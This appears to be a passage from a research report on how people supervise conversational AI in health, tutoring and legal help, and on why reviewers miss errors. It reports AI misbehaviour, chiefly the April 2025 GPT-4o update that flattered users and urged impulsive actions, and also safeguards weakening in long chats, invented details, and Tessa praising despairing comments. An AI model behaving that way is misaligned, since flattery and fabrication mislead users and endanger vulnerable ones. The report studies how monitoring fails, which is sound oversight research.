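With forcing, participants corrected more than three times as large a share of the AI's mistakes, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing brought no clear gain across all meals. Based on the averages, participants with forcing were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was correct, compared with about 72% in the simpler designs, so forcing may have made them reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Showing the AI's confidence when it was uncertain, as one of the simpler designs did, also made no significant difference.

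People liked the most effective designs least. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding thinking found the best replacement for the right ingredient 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. The others did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A 30-second wait per message would add 50 minutes to the workday of a nurse who reviews 100 messages a day. Writing a full reply before seeing the draft would take longer and make the draft pointless. A quicker option could be to have reviewers answer one question before they see the draft, such as how soon the patient needs to be seen. A physician who had already answered "today" might notice that a draft treated a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach virus.

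However, judging first does not protect people from an AI's inflated confidence. Li and colleagues' participants all made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and the overconfident AI still misled them.

Later work has extended the idea to language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Everett and colleagues had clinicians use AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than clinicians using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Overall diagnostic scores do not show how many of the AI's errors the clinicians caught. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies cognitive forcing in AI-assisted writing, and cautions that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance.

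### A second model that looks for errors

A critic is a model that reads another model's answer and points out possible mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of other contractors. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs.

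Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. The assisted reviews covered the serious problems more fully than reviews by contractors working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by contractors working alone. Longer lists of problems contain more real errors but also more false ones, so designers cannot simply ask a critic to find everything.

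CriticGPT also checked answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

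Flags may also draw reviewers' attention away from unflagged errors. In the breast-screening study described earlier, readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used its prompts than when they read without them. CriticGPT's users seldom added their own comments, perhaps because of the same effect or because few problems remained.

In an invented example, a reviewer working alone catches 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 drafts. With a critic, she confirms 80% of the errors it flags but notices only 20% of the rest. If the critic flags 40 of the errors, she catches 34. If it flags only 20, she catches 22, fewer than she did alone. If the critic also flags 10% of the 950 correct drafts, she has 95 false alarms to clear in either case. An operator therefore needs to know the critic's catch rate on the kind of error that matters most.

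### Evidence without a verdict

A second model can also collect evidence and leave the judgement to the reviewer. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared this with more directive help. They used 1,918 sentences, taken from answers by Google's Gemini models, that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority.

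The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The majority verdict of several paid online raters per sentence was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

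The researchers then tried ten ways of helping the raters. Showing only search results and quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies raters were right on about 85% of the 280 hard sentences. When raters also saw the fact-checker's verdicts, reasoning and confidence, they relied too much on the fact-checker. A legal service could similarly show the relevant court rule beside a draft answer without grading the draft.

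As raters gained experience, the benefit of the evidence faded to nothing, and the more directive forms of help made their verdicts worse. An operator who tests such a tool only in its first week could keep using it long after it has stopped helping. The results also depend on pooling several people's verdicts on single sentences, whereas a clinic may have one nurse reading a whole conversation.

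### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security officers search X-ray images for weapons that are rarely there. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a pre-recorded image of a dangerous item into the X-ray of a real bag. A message appears when the officer finds the projected item, misses it, or raises an alarm although the software projected nothing (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). Airports also use the results to measure officers' detection performance, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

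The method may help reviewers by making targets more common, which should counter the tendency to miss rare ones, and by giving feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. But its wide use does not prove that officers find more real weapons, which are too rare to give a reliable count. Officers might also just learn to recognise the projected images.

The model of a reviewer's threshold from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much planted errors could help. If a chatbot makes 10 errors in 1,000 messages, the reviewer in that model catches about one. Adding 42 planted errors brings the share of wrong messages to 5%. If the reviewer adjusts to the new share, they catch 32% of errors instead of 10%, or about three of the ten real ones, but they also wrongly flag about seven correct messages. Catching six real errors would take about 240 planted errors and produce about 45 false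 flags. These estimates are based on the assumptions that the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from real ones and that feedback does not improve the reviewer's skill.

Planting errors in a medical chat is also riskier than projecting a picture onto a bag. In pre-send review, the software would have to block every planted draft that a reviewer approved, then show the reviewer the genuine one. Under live supervision, the patient would read the mistake. Auditors could work safely with altered copies of finished conversations, but each planted error would have to fit what the user had said. Feedback may also have side effects. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, which combined feedback with a warning, people became less willing to accept correct advice.

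There appears to be no published trial of planted errors with feedback for people who review a conversational system.

### Separating the interview from the advice

Vedadi and colleagues changed the reviewer's job. In g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), the version described earlier, a physician approves the advice after AMIE's interview, so nobody has to watch the chat and the physician can judge the whole case at once.

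Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, called the "clinician cockpit". It shows the transcript on the left, a structured case note in the middle and the proposed message to the patient on the right. The reviewing physician can edit both the note and the message.

Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios by text chat. Each scenario was run three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (who often work under a doctor's supervision). The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

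| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning-sign symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases where edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

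Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study. Physicians spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, the physicians described reviewing and editing as hard work.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. In 43.3% of cases, the independent raters also judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. g-AMIE's diagnoses were good to begin with, so edits had more room to make them worse than better, which may explain part of this. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note should contain, and the reviewers had no special training for the task.

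The reviewing physicians did better with invented details. g-AMIE put false information into its notes about as often as the clinicians misremembered what patients had said, and the physicians consistently corrected these mistakes. They could check such details against the transcript, which fits Sánchez's suggestion about output that is easy to check. But they could not use the transcript to find out how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked.

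The patients were actors, the scenarios had known answers, and all contact was by text. The clinicians were also not used to withholding advice, so the table is not a fair test of how well they normally practice. The study had no comparison group that reviewed g-AMIE's cases without the cockpit, so it cannot show whether the new arrangement helped physicians catch more errors. It also did not use planted errors to measure a catch rate.

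### What has been tested on conversations

Of the remedies in this section, only the g-AMIE arrangement has been tested with qualified reviewers and whole conversations.

| Remedy | Who judged the AI's work | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that matches confidence | Online participants | Single answers to exam and trivia questions |
| Judging first | Online participants; clinicians in Everett's trial | Meal choices; diagnoses |
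| A critic | Paid programmers | Mostly single programs |
| Evidence without a verdict | Paid online raters | Single sentences |
| Planted errors with feedback | Airport security officers | X-ray images |
| Separate interview and advice | Experienced primary care physicians | Simulated patient conversations, with notes and messages |

A hospital that adopts any of the other five aids for a chatbot is relying on results from a different task. Some may transfer well, since a physician can use a quotation from a treatment guideline much as an online rater uses a search result. Others could work differently with professionals, who know more than the participants in these experiments but have less time per message than CriticGPT's reviewers. A hospital could test an aid by randomly splitting its own reviewers into two groups, giving the aid to only one, planting the same errors in both groups'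 drafts, and comparing their catch rates, false flags and time per message.

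## Supervised systems in use in health, tutoring and legal help

Patients, pupils and legal clients already use conversational systems that people supervise. Studies of these services show how reviewers behave when messages keep arriving and nobody has planted errors. Most of the studies count approvals, edits and delays, but hardly any count the errors reviewers missed.

### What tutors changed in LearnLM's drafts

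In the LearnLM trial, 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, were on call online during school hours. When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the Eedi mathematics platform alerted the tutors. It then randomly assigned the pupil to either a tutor working without LearnLM or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. Supervising tutors had to revise each message LearnLM drafted until they would be satisfied to send it as their own.

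*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts in seven weeks and that tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The headline figure of 76.4% also includes drafts in which tutors changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or swap an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters.

Tutors most often intervened to change the pace (44.3% of edits), typically to let a pupil move on after finding the right answer. LearnLM tended to keep asking why the answer was right, and all five tutors interviewed said this frustrated pupils. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate. In one, LearnLM had asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class. A further 19.5% changed the tone.

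After the trial, an AI model sorted the edits by purpose, and researchers and two tutors checked its work. They found no harmful content in LearnLM's drafts, but they did find five errors. LearnLM had asked for three numbers instead of two, twice misstated a pupil's answer, and once inserted Chinese characters. It had also asked a pupil to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2. The tutor corrected this by changing one character, the 2 to a 3, so the 76.4% of drafts with "zero or minimal edits" includes one with a mathematical error.

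The published error rate of 0.1% is these five errors divided by all 3,617 drafts, but the researchers describe searching only the 926 that tutors had edited. If the tutors caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians did in the patient-message simulation, LearnLM made about 15 errors, still only 0.4% of its drafts, and ten of them reached pupils.

A health or legal chatbot may not do as well as LearnLM did in tutoring. The platform gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the misconception that probably caused it and an explanation of the right answer. Tutors could check a draft against the same material, but a nurse reviewing advice about chest pain has no correct answer to compare it with.

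### How many pupils one tutor can supervise

Tutors switched between teaching and supervising within the same lesson, so the trial could not measure how many pupils a tutor could handle in each role. The researchers estimated this afterwards in an informal exercise. Six tutors did their usual work while six others played pupils, opening a new conversation every minute until the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left them waiting for more than a minute.

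| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a conversation | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Estimated conversations per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per conversation | £1.00 | £0.86 |

In the trial, a supervised conversation typically had about eight turns. At 41 conversations an hour, a tutor would have to judge about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. That may be long enough to approve a one-line question about fractions, but it leaves little time to reread the conversation. The exercise also stopped when tutors could no longer keep up, and nobody counted how many errors they were missing by then. The figure of 3.5 pupils is therefore an estimate of the most a tutor can supervise, and a safe number may be lower.

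### What the pupils learned

On their second attempt at the same question, 93.0% of pupils answered correctly after help from supervised LearnLM, compared with 91.2% after help from a tutor alone and 65.4% after only a written hint. The first question of the next unit was a harder test and covered a new topic. Pupils got it right 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session and 60.7% after a session with a tutor alone, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers put the probability that LearnLM really did better at 93.6%, so the advantage is likely but not established.

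The trial compared tutoring with AI drafts to tutoring without them. No pupil used LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial cannot show whether the tutors' edits improved learning or whether unedited drafts would have done equally well. Although a tutor approved every message, Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* concludes that the results suggest AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

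The same notes describe a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot with 1,000 younger pupils. The tool suggests three replies, which the tutor can choose from, edit or regenerate. Pupils whose tutors used it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached nine points for pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Choosing among three replies may make a tutor think more than approving one, but the trial did not compare the two.

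*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports a Stanford research brief's finding that adding human oversight to AI tutors improved pupils' engagement but not their achievement. The brief also cites a study in which 40% to 47% of pupils never used an AI platform when left to work independently. A supervising adult may therefore help most by keeping pupils working, which is different from catching errors.

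### Two larger trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in spring 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it has 1,525 pupils in ten schools and lasts 12 weeks. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered a design with four groups, in which each pupil stays in one group throughout:

- standard videos and practice questions, without a tutor;
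- an AI tutor that knows the current question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception;
- the same AI tutor with the pupil's past results and earlier misconceptions as well;
- a human tutor without AI.

A human tutor reviews every AI message before the pupil sees it. The main outcome is a standardised mathematics test from outside the platform, which should measure lasting learning better than the next quiz question did.

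Comparing the two AI groups will show the effect of adding stored user data to a dialogue policy. With its planned sample size, the trial had only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the groups, so it could easily miss a small benefit. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but appears not to have published any by early October.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Goel (2026) registered a third trial, with 28 schools and about 15,000 pupils, for the 2026–27 school year. The AI tutor starts a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. The registration does not mention anyone reviewing messages before pupils see them. If nobody does, the service will have replaced human review before sending with human help on request. Frustrated pupils may well ask for help, but a pupil who does not realise the AI tutor has taught them a false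 rule has no reason to.

Both trials measure how much pupils learn. Neither registration lists the share of AI errors that tutors catch as an outcome, and neither includes a comparison of the same AI with and without review.

### CataractBot and its delayed verdicts

CataractBot uses WhatsApp to answer questions about cataract surgery from patients of an eye hospital in Bangalore, India, and the relatives who look after them. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 weeks of use, in which 318 people sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors reviewed the medical answers, and two patient coordinators reviewed answers about practical matters such as appointments and insurance.

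After about nine seconds, the patient receives an answer drawn from the hospital's own material and marked as unverified. The expert sees the question, the answer and some details about the patient, and decides whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If it is, the patient learns that the answer is verified. Otherwise, the patient is told to expect a correction, which the expert types and the chatbot merges into a new answer.

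This keeps the patient from waiting, but lets an error reach them before a doctor checks the answer. Verification took 160 minutes on average, so someone who asks whether they may drink coffee before surgery could drink it long before a doctor sees the answer. The system was designed to involve a second expert when the first had not replied within three hours, and it did so for 52% of medical questions and 69% of practical ones.

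Excluding small talk, experts verified 91.7% of the answers. They left 1.3% of medical answers and 25.1% of practical ones unverified. The practical figure was higher mainly because users sent so many questions on the day before surgery, often the same one several times. Many of these questions concerned one patient's own schedule, so the answers could not go into the chatbot's knowledge base and did not reduce the coordinators' later work. In 18 cases, an expert rejected an answer but never supplied a correction, despite reminders.

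### What the CataractBot verdicts measured

Experts marked 76% of the answers as accurate and complete and rejected 18%. In 45% of the rejected answers, the chatbot said it did not know rather than stating something false. When doctors corrected medical answers, 66% of their corrections added missing information and only 8% changed a fact.

Doctors disagreed about some of those facts. One approved the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the knowledge base. The chatbot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it according to their own preferences. A monitoring system that used their judgments as labels would have counted the same answer as right or wrong depending on which doctor reviewed it.

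Workload also affected the experts' verdicts. Experts could send a question to a colleague if the chatbot had misclassified it as medical or practical, and they did this for 6% of questions. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 of these and found that the chatbot had classified all of them correctly. Doctors had passed simple medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to the coordinators. Counting these transfers as errors would have overstated the chatbot's error rate.

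The study came closer than most to checking its reviewers. A senior surgeon decided which verified answers should enter the knowledge base and approved 71% of those reviewed, editing about half of the approved answers first. A rejection did not necessarily mean that the first expert had made a mistake, since some answers applied only to one patient. The researchers also searched almost all the conversations and found invented information in five answers. In one, the chatbot told a patient that the surgical team already had their test reports, which it could not have known. The paper does not report how many of the five the experts had approved.

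ASHABot, a later system from the same line of research, serves community health workers in India and sends questions it cannot answer to the workers' supervisors (Ramjee et al., 2025). The supervisors worried about the extra work and about being accountable for the answers, while the health workers treated the chatbot as an authority. Supervisors see only the questions the chatbot could not answer, which saves labour but leaves them unable to catch wrong answers that it did give.

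### Staff who read a therapy chatbot's messages

Therabot is a generative chatbot for mental health treatment, developed at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

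Clinicians and researchers read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times about safety, for instance when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Participants had already read the unsuitable replies, so a correction could help only if it came before they acted on them.

These 28 contacts show that supervisors had to intervene even in a small trial with carefully selected participants. The share of dangerous moments that staff caught is unknown, because nobody planted errors or reported a second, independent reading of the messages. The trial also had no group that used Therabot without supervision, so it showed benefits only for a chatbot supervised by trained staff. A company that offers a similar chatbot without such staff cannot assume that its users would be as safe.

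### AI drafts of replies to patients

Hospitals have routinely used AI to draft replies to patients' messages since 2023. A clinician can start from the draft or write a new reply, so this too is pre-send review. Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, the clinicians used 20% of the drafts. They did not answer messages faster but reported less mental burden and exhaustion.

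Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) also found no time savings at the University of California San Diego. Physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies that were about 18% longer, while the time they spent replying did not change. The extra reading time could mean that they checked the drafts carefully, or only that they had two texts to read instead of one.

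Clinicians in the Stanford study may have left 80% of drafts unused for reasons other than errors. A two-word reply may have been enough, the patient may have needed a phone call, or typing may have been quicker than editing. The 20% they used may also have included unsafe drafts. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, more than a third of physicians sent each dangerous draft unedited. In routine use, nobody knows which drafts are dangerous, so an operator can learn about convenience from the share of drafts that clinicians use, but very little about safety.

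### Utah's rule for ending physician review

Most services keep their reviewers indefinitely, but Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, which began in January 2026, has a rule for when the system can work without them. The system asks patients questions and then renews their existing prescriptions for common medicines. Politico reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

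With a fixed number, everyone knows in advance how much evidence the state requires, but how much assurance it gives depends on how many errors the reviewers notice. If they find no errors in 250 renewals and would have noticed every one, the true error rate is probably below 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If they notice only one error in three, the limit rises to about 3.6%. At that rate, 10,000 later renewals could include about 360 mistakes, and physicians would no longer be reviewing them.

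The count may also no longer apply if Doctronic changes the system or sicker patients start to use it. A safer rule would restart the count after each substantial change and have physicians keep reviewing a random sample of later renewals, at a rate they can sustain.

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice is a network of British charities that gives free advice on problems such as benefits, debt and housing. Its advisers, many of them volunteers, often need to ask a supervisor before they answer a client. The UK government's Incubator for AI worked with Citizens Advice to develop Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sites, including GOV.UK and the Citizens Advice site. A supervisor checks the draft before the adviser uses it.

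The AI's draft thus passes through two people before it reaches the client. The supervisor judges the draft, and the adviser, who has heard the client's story, decides how it applies. This second step may catch a rule that is correct in general but wrong for the client's circumstances. But it can weaken the check if the supervisor assumes the adviser will notice problems and the adviser takes the supervisor's approval as proof that the draft is correct. Both may feel rushed when a client is waiting on the phone.

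The developers reported that supervisors approved about 80% of Caddy's answers in the pilot and that advisers reached answers in roughly half the time. Supervisors had previously worked out answers themselves, but with Caddy they mostly approved or rejected a draft. This saves time but may make them less likely to think of a point the draft omits. The published results do not include a test of how many wrong drafts supervisors approved.

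There is almost no other evidence on oversight in legal help. Published tests of Alaska's probate assistant and British Columbia's Beagle+ measure how accurate the chatbots' answers are, not how well people oversee them. Education has more studies, but few of them concern oversight. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March 2026, and still calls the evidence "sparse".

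The services with figures on reviewers' decisions differ so much that their approval rates cannot be ranked:

| Service | Who reviewed, and when | Time pressure | What reviewers did | Check on the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM | Tutors, before the pupil saw the message | Several live chats at once | Sent 74.4% of drafts unchanged | Tutors and researchers re-examined the edited drafts |
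| CataractBot | Doctors and coordinators, after the patient saw the answer | A verdict took 160 minutes on average; backlog before surgery | Marked 76% as accurate and complete | A senior surgeon reviewed some verified answers |
| Therabot | Clinicians and researchers, after the participant saw the message | A correction had to arrive before the participant acted | Contacted participants 28 times | None reported |
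| Draft replies at Stanford | Clinicians, before the patient saw the reply | Ordinary clinical workload | Used 20% of drafts | None reported |
| Caddy | Supervisors, before the adviser used the answer | A client could be waiting | Approved about 80% of answers | None reported |

### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

An approved draft may be right, or it may be wrong without the reviewer having noticed. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate (here counting any change to a right draft), the approval rate is

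$$A=(1-e)(1-f)+e(1-c)$$

The first term covers the good drafts and the second the missed errors. An operator who knows only *A* cannot work out the other three. Two invented services with 1,000 drafts each can have the same approval rate but very different results:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer changes | 18 | 60 |
| Right drafts that the reviewer changes | 222 | 180 |
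| Approval rate | 76% | 76% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong messages that reach users | 2 | 140 |

Both match LearnLM's headline approval rate, so that rate can't show which one the trial was closer to. It was probably much closer to the first, because the audit found few errors in the edited drafts and a teacher can easily check school mathematics.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of every 1,000 drafts wrong, and its reviewer at first edits 60 of the wrong drafts and 180 of the right ones, approving the other 76%. After some months she trusts the chatbot more and edits half as many of each. Her approval rate rises to 88%, and the number of wrong messages that reach users rises from 40 to 70, although the chatbot has not changed. A manager would see fewer edits and faster replies, and quality would appear to be improving.

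Tutors' trust in the AI grew during the LearnLM trial. Their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, and one tutor said she had started to feel disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. This trust may have been justified, since the drafts were good, but even justified trust can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Experts marked 65.6% of CataractBot's answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks, and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the knowledge base, which grew as experts corrected it. The share of "I don't know" replies fell by almost 8 percentage points, which is good evidence that the larger knowledge base explains part of the rise. The remaining 11 or more percentage points could be due to better answers, but also to doctors becoming less demanding as they came to trust the bot, or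 growing tired of writing corrections. To separate these causes, one doctor could grade a mixture of early and late answers without knowing their dates.

Checking approved drafts would cost much less than running another trial, because Eedi's platform stored every draft and decision. Independent teachers could grade a random 300 of the 2,691 drafts that tutors sent unchanged. If they found no errors, the error rate among all 2,691 would probably be below 1%, or fewer than about 27 messages. If they found six, about 54 errors had probably reached pupils, ten times as many as the audit found in the edited drafts. The teachers would need to grade the drafts without knowing that a tutor had approved them, and including a few planted errors would show how many mistakes they miss.

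### Calibration over time

None of the published evaluations described here measured calibration over time, and their results do not include a confidence figure for each answer. Sachdeva and colleagues came closest by tracking experts' verdicts over 24 weeks, but a rising share of approved answers does not show whether the chatbot's confidence was lower for doubtful answers.

CataractBot gave one crude signal of confidence by either offering an answer or saying that it did not know. Experts rejected about 174 of the roughly 1,556 answers it offered, or 11%. An operator could track this rate monthly. If it rose while "I don't know" replies became rarer, the chatbot would be answering questions that it should have left to a person. The rate would not reflect changes in how certain the answers sounded, and monthly comparisons would be reliable only if the experts' standards stayed the same.

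The second Eedi trial offers a better opportunity to test whether adding a pupil's history changes calibration, and whether the difference grows over 12 weeks. Its two AI groups differ only in the stored data the system receives, pupils are assigned to them at random, and tutors judge every draft. Researchers could run this test if the platform also recorded the model's word probabilities and independent teachers graded a random sample of drafts from each group.

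## Case reports of changes and errors that oversight missed

Publicly reported incidents can show how oversight fails and how long a problem lasts before someone acts, but not how often this happens, because errors that nobody noticed or that staff quietly fixed leave no report. None of the organisations below published confidence figures alongside answers labelled correct or incorrect, so these cases show changed behaviour and errors rather than measured calibration drift.

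A test for changes in a system's behavior can miss errors that were there from the start. Such a test might have detected the update to GPT-4o, or the new version of Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot. It would probably have missed the errors in New York City's chatbot for businesses, which seems to have given wrong answers since launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered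 users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company's launch checks did not include a test for it. The other tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

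The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage patterns. These mostly measured whether people liked the model, and the extra reward had trained the model to be liked. The testers' unease was vague but did not depend on users' approval. Still, a company cannot hold back every update that makes a tester uneasy, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

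OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's written instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem lasted about five days, less than in the other cases, partly because OpenAI was watching for problems and had an earlier version to return to.

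Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some launches. In a later case, OpenAI reports that it paused access to a model built for long autonomous tasks after limited, monitored use inside the company exposed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed.

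OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later promised to announce such changes in future. Anyone monitoring ChatGPT's answers from outside would not have known when to start a new test.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This weakness did not depend on any particular update. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

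This drift occurs within a conversation and affects safe behaviour rather than calibration. It may have existed since launch, so an auditor would have to grade late turns separately to find it.

OpenAI does not say when it first learned of the weakness or who noticed it, so the delay is unknown. Its statement came after news of a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive interactions with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The statement describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, but it describes no such human review for self-harm. OpenAI also acknowledged that its automatic filter had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the filter rated the content as less serious than it was.

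Having people review these conversations would be difficult. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If software detected 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of all others, then out of a million messages it would flag 450 of the 500 relevant ones and almost 10,000 others. Reviewers would have to read about 23 flagged messages to find each relevant one.

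OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. Later that month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI designed this test itself and chose scenarios that models were likely to fail, so the figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Expert judgement is also an uncertain standard, because clinicians who rated the models' responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

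OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting figures, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%. If the figure refers to the share of safe responses, it cannot be a rise from 95%, so this test must have been harder than the one in October, and the two results do not form a trend.

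The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could affect a later conversation, and a reviewer who read only that conversation would not see where the error came from.

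### Tessa before and after its supplier's upgrade

The chatbot Tessa went through a successful review but later failed. Researchers designed it to deliver an eating disorder prevention programme to women at risk. It ran on a platform from the company X2AI, later called Cass, and was meant to send only prewritten replies.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven team members reviewed transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. They found that the chatbot, Tessa, sometimes praised harmful or despairing comments. When it asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one replied that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team replaced most of Tessa's automatic praise with neutral replies and wrote separate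 responses to negative comments. From 10 March 2020, after many of these changes, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found several errors, all minor.

These faults came from the original design, so the team had caught early errors rather than drift. The reviewers spent at most 60 hours on more than 150,000 messages, or less than two seconds per message. That may be enough to spot an absurd reply in a short text chat, but they could easily miss subtler errors. They had no scoring guide, and the paper does not report how many bad replies they missed.

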